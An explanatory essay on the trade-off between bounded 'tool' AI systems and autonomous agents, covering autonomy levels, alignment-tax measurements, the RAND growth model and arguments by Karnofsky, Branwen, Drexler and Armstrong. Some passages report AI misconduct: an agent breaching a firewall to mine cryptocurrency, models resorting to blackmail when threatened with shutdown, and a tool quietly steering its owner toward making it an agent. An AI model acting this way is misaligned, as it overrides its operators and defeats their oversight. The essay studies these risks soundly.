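# Can tool-like AI compete with autonomous agents? Performance costs and the pressure toward autonomy

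## What is the dispute over tools and autonomous agents?

A bounded system is an AI system limited to advice, prediction or a fixed task, with consequential actions left to people. An autonomous agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out without approval of each one. Since about 2011 some AI safety researchers have urged developers to build bounded systems where they can, because a system that only advises has fewer ways to do damage by itself. Critics answer that agents will do more, faster and for less money, so companies, armies and ordinary users will choose them whatever the researchers recommend. (The older literature calls bounded systems "tool AI", and the name survives in much of the debate.)

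Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between one human decision and the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it similarly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from capability. Even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of a system with little agency and a lot of autonomy is a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised.

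### One trip at four levels

Suppose a traveler wants three days in Lisbon in May for under €900. An AI system that only gives advice compares flights and hotels, ranks them and explains the ranking, but leaves the traveler to buy the ticket on the airline's website. A system that drafts a booking for approval picks the flight and hotel, fills in the passenger details and stops at the payment page until the traveler confirms. Both systems are bounded because the traveler still decides whether to spend the money.

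With action under watch, the traveler gives the system a goal and a budget, and the system books one item after another while the traveler follows a running list and can halt the process. With action alone, nobody follows the list. If the airline cancels the outbound flight overnight, the system buys a seat on another flight and the traveler finds out in the morning. A system that works in either way is an autonomous agent.

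Writers on automation often describe the same differences by where the human stands in relation to a loop. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. The IT Law Wiki reproduces a definition of a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. Only the on-the-loop weapon can therefore attack when the person does nothing. DiNapoli notes that US nuclear policy also uses the phrase, forbidding executive agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical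 to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Calling a product an "agent" does not establish how much autonomy it has. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In November 2026 the booking platform Travelport, the card network Mastercard and two partners announced that an AI travel agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. It was a demonstration, with no date for a commercial launch. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user still had to approve the specific booking and price before payment. The payment system could then compare the transaction with that approval and stop it if they did not match, and any later purchase would have needed a new approval.

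Engineers have drawn up finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are another such scale. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request, which is for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy, and change only how much the user does. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on demand. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent. A consultant comments on the agent's plan. An approver steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer receives the finished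 report and has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

A single autonomy level can mislead, though. A booking system that plans everything itself and asks a person only to approve the payment is at level four of five, yet that person still decides whether to spend the money. For safety, it probably matters more which decisions people make than how many. Leaving a decision to a person also helps only if they think about it, and Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged approvers will approve requests without considering them.

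### Karnofsky's "tool mode"

The best-known argument for bounded systems dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the safety of future AI. In the part reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute assumed any artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities) would be an agent.

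Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores many routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no goal that depends on the driver following its route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

In Karnofsky's more general account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, whereas the agent executes A. Programmers can have a system stop after the calculation if that step is separable from the execution, and Karnofsky thought it was in most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,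 could just as easily display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from one common picture of an "oracle", an AI with its own goals that people confine and question. Those people must worry about what the oracle is trying to achieve. A tool in Karnofsky's sense is not trying to achieve anything, though it may still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

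Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute doubted that a tool AI could be very intelligent. He had already argued that an AI needs goals even to think well, since it has to decide what to learn and how to pick a good answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed again to existing software. Yudkowsky's later *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classed the proposal as a kind of oracle after all, a "planning Oracle".

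Another objection was that a tool might need more data than D contains, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could report which further data would help and why, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. This is sensible engineering, but it also gradually gives the tool autonomy.

Karnofsky gave only two paragraphs to the most prominent objection in 2026, that people will build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky replied that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security against such people. In 2012 one could imagine that only a reckless few would build agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports that by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose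 agents. In September 2026 Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). A travel company that introduces such an agent is hardly seeking power; it expects its customers to like the service. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence.

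### Why agency looks like the dangerous ingredient

Many supporters of bounded systems locate the danger of advanced AI in agency more than in intelligence. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, has worked this view out in some detail. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

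- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favors winning over losing. A classifier trained only to fit its observations lacks it, but acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one class double weight.
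- **Intelligence** covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of these cuts the risk substantially. An intelligent, goal-directed system cannot affect the world without affordances, and if it has many affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

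*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that developers do not know how to state a goal so exactly that no harmful reading of it remains. It also argues that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it succeed. LawZero adds that training can produce goals nobody chose, which it calls implicit agency. LawZero's main real-world example, in *Goals Without Authors*, comes from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a way through the company's firewall and diverted its processors to mining cryptocurrency. The laboratory evidence is more contrived. In one Anthropic experiment, models threatened with shutdown resorted to blackmail, but a Claude model instructed to put ethical principles first stopped doing so. LawZero objects to uncontrolled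 or dangerous agency in systems able to do serious harm, not to all agency.

The pillars also help to sort bounded systems by which pillar is limited. A system that drafts a booking and waits for approval may pursue its goal quite hard, but its designers have restricted its affordances. A program that only forecasts air fares has too little knowledge to do much else. A non-agentic design is a bounded system built to pursue no goals of its own in the world, however intelligent it is. One example is LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true and receive no reward for the consequences of its estimates.

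None of these limits is hard to undo. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that someone could turn even a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, acting on the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. Karnofsky's two separable steps are also easy to join.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, argues that the features that make agency risky also make it good at solving problems. A user often cannot specify in advance every sub-goal and step a task will require, especially under uncertainty. An agent can fill them in, which is what a traveler wants when a flight is cancelled at three in the morning.

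### What the safer design gives up

Agents in late 2026 can complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it takes people. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

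AI models do less well on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Booking a trip involves both kinds of task. Software can check the dates and the price, but whether the hotel will suit a couple with a toddler is a matter of judgment.

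A safer AI design protects people only if it is used, so the dispute is about whether it loses to the autonomous design, by how much, and for whom. Its performance cost is whatever it loses in quality, speed, money or range of use. The literature often calls this the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". A safer design is competitive if that cost is small enough that users and developers choose it without being forced to.

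Optimists expect bounded systems to perform nearly as well as autonomous agents and to lose no accuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, accuracy and safety reinforce each other in a predictor of the Scientist AI type. Accuracy is only part of performance, however, because someone still has to buy the ticket after a system forecasts air fares perfectly. Pessimists argue that keeping people involved takes time and may not improve the result. Feng and colleagues recognize that user involvement can help or hurt. Small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, but when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervention can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

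Requiring human approval also burdens some users much more than others. One traveler can approve a booking in a few seconds, but a company that arranges ten thousand trips a month has to pay people to press a button, and a competitor that does without them can charge less. An army, or an AI developer racing another, may worry less about the expense than about coming second. Parties other than the user can also limit an agent's autonomy. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travelers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

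## How can the cost of a safer design be measured?

A company that arranges ten thousand trips a month can compare a bounded booking system with an autonomous one in four ways, which may give different results. It can give both systems the same budget and count the bad bookings, which measures the quality lost at equal spending. It can set a standard that both must meet and see how much more the bounded system costs in computing and staff time, which measures the extra spending at equal quality. It can measure delay. An approval that takes a few seconds at noon takes five hours if the request arrives at three in the morning. Finally, it can list the jobs that the bounded system cannot do, such as rebooking a stranded traveler while the whole office is asleep. These lost uses are easy to overlook because the company has no records of a service it doesn't offer.

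These measures can be partly converted into one another. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If a safer model answers less well, its developer can have it answer each question twice and keep the better answer. If this restores the original quality, the safer model needs 100% more computing per question. If only a tenth of questions need four attempts and the rest need one, the average increase is 30%. (Leike gives 40% because he counts all four attempts as extra.) Similarly, a travel company can exchange a delay for higher wage costs by hiring night staff.

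Leike also counts what a developer spends before release. Making InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The work took about nine months the first time, but later took about three. These costs come once per model, unlike the cost of human approval, which recurs with every decision.

### From "alignment tax" to test scores

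The phrase "alignment tax" grew out of a claim that alignment delays AI development. EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the tax need not be monetary.

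Technical papers have since narrowed the meaning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that "safety tax" is also used more narrowly to mean lost reasoning ability, and proposes "safety cost" for any loss of usefulness on harmless requests. If a model refuses to help a student with ordinary chemistry homework, the student loses useful help, which counts as a safety cost even though the model could still pass the exam.

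The before-and-after comparisons have given mixed results. Canale (2026) recounts in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that InstructGPT's scores fell on some language tests, and that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing the original training data back in. In another set of experiments, training on human feedback weakened models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but improved models with 13 and 52 billion, an improvement called an "alignment bonus".

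Canale measures the tax at a fixed level of safety. Otherwise, a safeguard that imposed no tax would rate well even if it stopped nothing. Canale also reanalyzed data on small text classifiers and found that the computing needed to keep successful attacks below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much defensive training. Other risks followed different curves, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

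Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations with its models and block harmful content. According to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It needs less computing because it runs a very lightweight check on every conversation and a more intensive one only on those that look suspicious.

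In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), about 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Its average score across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

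Both measures make a model safer without limiting its autonomy, so a company could install them in a fully autonomous agent. They are good evidence that some safety improvements have only small drawbacks, but they don't show how much is lost by making a system wait for a person.

### Why a test score can mislead

Two systems with similar test scores can have very different running costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in business, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To get 76% of cases right with human help, one needed people to review 39.2% of the cases and the other only 29.6%. For every thousand cases, that is a difference of 96 reviews, or $4,800 at $50 each. The second system probably needed fewer reviews because its confidence was a better guide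 to which answers were wrong, so people could skip more of the correct ones.

Standard tests can also overstate how much performance a safer design loses. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, even though it did worse on some tests. On typical requests, human raters preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The untuned models were hard to direct, which the standard tests did not measure.

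How much a given cost matters also depends on the market. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards blocked some legitimate uses, and the rivals became more widely used, though they also differed in other ways. A far larger tax may be tolerable when there are no customers to lose. Leike's example is AI that does safety research on the next model. If that research would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

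### When does a human check pay for itself?

A human check is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the reduction in the probability of an error multiplied by the loss from one error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version of this rule that accounts for errors that remain after review.

Suppose reviewing a decision costs $50 and cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. Over a thousand decisions, the reviews cost $50,000 and prevent 15 errors, or about $3,333 per error prevented. Review saves money if an error costs more than that. A hotel booked for the wrong night rarely will, but a payment to the wrong account easily could. If a clerk on $30 an hour needs only one minute per booking, the review costs 50 cents and the threshold drops to about $33, assuming the shorter review catches as many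 errors.

By the same arithmetic, human review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If the system's own error rate falls to 0.6% and reviewed decisions are still wrong 0.5% of the time, the $50 spent on review lowers the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so it is justified only if an error costs more than $50,000. Once the system alone makes fewer errors than remain after review, review is not worth paying for, however much an error costs. Whether real reviewers reduce errors at all has to be tested in experiments on human supervision.

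A company that follows the rule will check some decisions more strictly than others. It might have a person confirm a payment amount even when the software is 98% confident, but accept a seat preference at 80%. It also needs to know the error rate, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. In an experiment with AI models as reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that models given the true error rate usually checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near the break-even point. When 30% of the drafts contained errors but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the models checked less and let more errors through.

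*Counting the Bandages* also applies the rule in reverse, using a trial in which consultants did a task chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the calculation works for any trial that reports both time and error rates.

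Reviewers' wages understate the cost of review when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost for the delay that each extra minute of checking causes for every other task in the queue. This cost is close to zero when the reviewer has free time, but it can exceed the wage when their inbox is full.

How much review is worthwhile also depends on whether errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this choice. If errors stay where they occur, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If one mistake contaminates later actions, harm rises faster than the number of unreviewed actions, and reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one example, the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, yet the best policy is to review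 about a fifth of the actions. A booking agent that gets the arrival date wrong goes on to book the wrong hotel nights and the wrong train, so checking the date is worth more than checking the train.

### The RAND model of a tool economy and an agent economy

These rules measure what a safer design gives up in a single decision. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, estimated what an entire economy would give up by using AI only as a tool. Its model follows two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 that start out identical and differ only in what AI is allowed to do.

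In "Tool World", output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, technology *A* and the number of human workers *H*:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

"Agent World" adds the number of AI agents, *M*, to the workforce, each worth ω human workers:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × M))^0.65

The exponents are conventional estimates of how output responds to capital and labor. With these values, adding enough agents to double the effective workforce would raise output by about 57%, even with no new machines or ideas. Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10.

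The number of agents is a multiple of the stock of computing hardware. Each year the economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of GDP in hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. The multiple is very uncertain, and its highest value is a thousand times its lowest. From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, the multiple also rises as computing gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

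Technology (*A*) improves through research. More research effort produces more new ideas each year, but each new idea takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes every human researcher 10–90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the research staff, each worth between 1 and 20 human researchers. Better technology makes all labor more productive, and part of the extra output is spent on more hardware, which allows more agents to run.

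Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values afresh for each run (a Monte Carlo simulation).

| Economy | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. On average, its GDP in 2045 was about 3.6 times Tool World's. Much of that multiple comes from extreme runs, in some of which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude richer. Compounding the median growth rates for twenty years makes Agent World only about 1.65 times as rich as Tool World.

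Tool World grew faster in roughly 2% of runs, by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. In these runs, agents were inefficient or hardware was scarce. The research equation for Agent World also omits the boost that tools give human researchers, which may help explain how its economy could grow more slowly.

The gap depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support, a number that Sytsma classes as highly speculative. Gains over Tool World were marginal in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers and enormous where they made up 90% or more. A government cannot infer from this how much of these gains a cap on agents would sacrifice, because agents were also cheap and plentiful in the runs where their share was highest.

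### How far to trust the gap

Much of the gap follows from how the model defines a tool. AI in Tool World adds no labor, so population growth limits economic growth, which is why Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising. Tools also help production only indirectly, through research. If an AI system lets one accountant do the work of three, that gain does not appear in the Tool World equation for output. The equation also leaves out the gain when a travel office uses software to prepare every booking and a clerk spends ten seconds approving each one. Many bounded systems would therefore fall between the two worlds, and the 3.8 points probably overstate what an economy would lose by relying on them.

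The model also treats AI and human labor as perfect substitutes, so agents can replace people in any job. If agents need people for some steps, the human workforce limits Agent World too, and its lead shrinks. Sytsma cites evidence that AI and human labor have so far complemented each other. But agents might also transform research more deeply than the model allows, and the gap could keep widening after 2045.

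Agent World also assumes that developers have solved alignment, that agents do no large-scale harm and that displaced workers cause no disruption. The model has one economy and no rivals, so it estimates what a society would give up, which can differ greatly from what a single firm or country would lose by holding back alone.

Sytsma also estimates the cost of delay. In the median run, bringing the takeoff forward by a year is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 5% a month, when future output is discounted at 8% a year. But the method attributes all of the economy's growth to takeoff. Even with ordinary growth of 2% a year, the same formula gives about 20% of GDP.

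Counting growth up to 2045, Sytsma finds that the safety benefit of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for its slower growth. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few runs with very high growth. If the growth gap persists beyond 2045, the range becomes 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the threshold to 2045 fairly modest compared with a possible catastrophe. Under the break-even rule, if a society valued avoiding an AI catastrophe at a hundred years of GDP, restraint would make up for the slower growth by lowering the probability of one by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, or by 2.4 to 7.7 points on the longer horizon.

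## Why might autonomous agents outcompete tools?

Sytsma's model leaves out competition, which is central to Gwern Branwen's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen expects agents to displace tools for two reasons. First, agents have an economic advantage because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, and the wait matters more as AI gets faster. Second, Branwen thinks a system that chooses its own actions learns better, so agents would give better answers even to users who only want advice.

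### A human step limits the whole job

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance that Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*S* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. Suppose a report takes seven hours to draft and a person then spends one hour reviewing it. If AI takes over the drafting, *f* is 7/8, and no AI can make the job more than eight times faster.

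| Speed of AI drafting | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 8 hours | 7 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times a person | 1 hour 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.4 times faster |
| 100 times a person | 1 hour 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 times faster |

The last column is the core of Branwen's case. Review adds little to the total time when drafting is slow, but it takes up nearly all of it once drafting takes four minutes. A company might then replace the reviewer with an AI that is worse in many respects because it is faster or cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that any tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, giving companies more reason to automate them.

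Amdahl's law applies to every slow step, though, not only to the human ones. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design: if writing the design code takes a fifth of the total time, writing it 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235. Faster writing may save no time if the code would have had to wait for a scheduled test anyway. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a team of AI agents barely helped when each step depended on the one before. Even on tasks that divided neatly, the teams fell well short of the speedup that Amdahl's law allows. A company that drops its one-hour review therefore gets the full 15-fold gain only if nothing else holds up the report.

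Some of the human time is also time that an autonomous agent would need. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the human effort *H* on a task made up of *E* decisions as

H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions in which the AI cannot infer what the person wants, so the person has to say. The other terms are the effort per decision of verifying the output (*v*), correcting errors (*c*) and dividing up the work (*d*). Letting an agent act alone can remove *v*, but it leaves ν. Suppose the person spends half of their hour explaining what the report should cover and half approving it. With an infinitely fast AI, the bounded system takes an hour and the autonomous agent takes half an hour, so the agent is at most twice as fast. In one of Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the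 task still doubled the total effort. Liang thinks this pattern is most likely to stop holding if agents learn a user's wishes during a task.

### More reviewers or fewer reviews

Amdahl's limit applies to the time each job takes, but a company can still finish more jobs by adding reviewers. If each review takes an hour, one reviewer can finish eight reports a day and a hundred can finish 800. Each report still takes over an hour, but that won't matter to a client who wants it by Friday. At $50 per review, though, the company would pay $40,000 a day in wages.

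If the company spot-checks one report in ten, the average human time falls to six minutes per report. But the other nine go out without approval, so for those the system is an autonomous agent.

A person can also check an agent's work at intervals during a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. For at least an 80% chance that each stretch between checks is error-free, by Liang's formula, the person should check every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the interval is 223 steps. Liang stresses that the number of checks still grows with the length of the job, but also says that each additional "nine" of reliability takes roughly the same engineering effort, and each one makes the interval about ten times longer. That is more encouraging for human oversight than Liang suggests, although 223 steps take longer to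 review than 22.

Software companies that use AI to increase their output already have to review far more code or review it less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. After about nine months of using AI, they were submitting twice as many code changes, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

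*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a code change in the public AI projects of 224 organizations. For changes with no sign of AI use, the rate stayed at about 80%. For the heaviest users of agents, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These users were already getting fewer reviews before they had agents, so agents don't explain the whole gap between the two groups. But the decline among the heaviest users is harder to explain by earlier differences, and Branwen's argument predicts it.

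Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can oversee fast AI work without slowing it down. Drexler distinguishes participating in a process from guiding it, by setting objectives and judging results, and from monitoring it for trouble. Only participation makes the process wait. Drexler applies this to basic AI research, where an unsupervised step produces a better algorithm and has no direct effect on the outside world. The argument works less well for payments or bookings, because the money may be gone before the person monitoring can object. Avoiding delay in those tasks means giving up human approval, the safeguard that made the system bounded.

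Drexler also replies that speed often doesn't matter. He expects AI to take control in missile defense and financial trading, where seconds count. But a board choosing where to build a factory has weeks, and an AI that could choose well could instead give the board a list of good options. The board would lose almost nothing by spending an afternoon on the list. Branwen's argument about delay therefore applies only where an hour matters or where there are too many decisions for people to handle. Many commercial decisions fall into the second group.

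Branwen adds that people want results more than advice, as a driver cares more about arriving than about getting good directions. Human review may also add errors, as Branwen says it eventually did when people and computers played chess as teams. Still, Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

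In the argument about intelligence, Branwen uses "action" broadly to include choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to work on a question, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. A system that makes these choices well wastes less effort on what it already knows.

Suppose a system must find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand results to locate the threshold to within a degree. If it can choose each test, it needs only ten, because it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Computer scientists call this active learning. The gain is rarely so large outside simple problems, but Branwen cites many areas of statistics and machine learning in which adaptive methods beat fixed ones.

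A fixed dataset sometimes contains almost nothing useful. Random movements of a robot arm will hardly ever include a successful grip, so a system that only studies recordings of them cannot learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. Data from experts is also incomplete. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained on their behavior never sees how to respond to those mistakes. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength.

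These examples show that control over learning is valuable, but most of them don't require giving the system authority over anything important. Chatbots already choose which parts of a text to concentrate on. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board. In the temperature example, an engineer could run the ten tests the system proposes and lose little time. Requiring human approval becomes a serious handicap when learning takes thousands of quick trials in the real world, as it might for the robot arm, though a good simulator can remove much of it.

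One of Branwen's cases is more troubling for supporters of bounded systems. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its own choices earn. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system took account of how a recommendation would affect later viewing, so it could lead viewers toward new interests. It nominally only advises, since the viewer still decides what to click, but it became more valuable by getting better at changing what people do.

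### An agent can always act as a tool

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent always matches or beats the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can restrict itself to giving advice, and it does better whenever taking action helps.

This claim is correct for the best possible system, since adding options cannot make the best option worse. Branwen attaches two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. These conditions are demanding for the systems that companies have actually trained, which are the ones buyers choose among. Branwen grants that agents can need much more computing to train, are harder to build and may use up data learning to make their extra choices. With the same budget, a developer might produce a better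 adviser by training a system only to advise. Branwen expects the agent to win eventually, as computing and datasets grow.

The proof also leaves out the harm from wrong actions. Suppose a tool earns a company $100 per job. An agent earns $110, but in one job out of a hundred it also makes a mistake that costs $2,000. On average the agent earns $90, so the tool is the better purchase. An ideal agent would only give advice on that one job, but it would have to know when it was about to make a mistake.

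An agent's ability to act as a tool doesn't give its user a reason to trust that it will. A booking system without access to a credit card cannot buy the wrong ticket. A system that has access but is instructed not to use it might offer equally good advice, but the traveler has to trust it to follow that instruction. Some buyers value a tool partly because it lacks such abilities.

### Could a tool lead to an agent by itself?

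Tools may also become agents for reasons other than competition. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan might do this without saying so, either as a side effect or by getting the owner to keep consulting the tool and following its recommendations.

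A commenter objected that a tool told to produce a plan and stop would simply stop. Armstrong answered that the plan itself could involve creating an agent, and added that a toy case of this is easy to construct but the main question is how far it generalizes. The argument applies to tools that search over plans of every kind and can model their own capabilities. Google Maps falls outside it because it searches only over routes.

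Such a tool might also present its plan misleadingly to get it accepted. Drexler suggests avoiding this by scoring advice on how well things would go *if* the person followed it. The score then doesn't depend on how likely the person is to follow the advice, so the tool can't raise it by being persuasive. This removes a motive for deception, but the best plan might still be to build an agent. An owner who rejects that plan has to settle for the second-best one, while a competitor might accept it.

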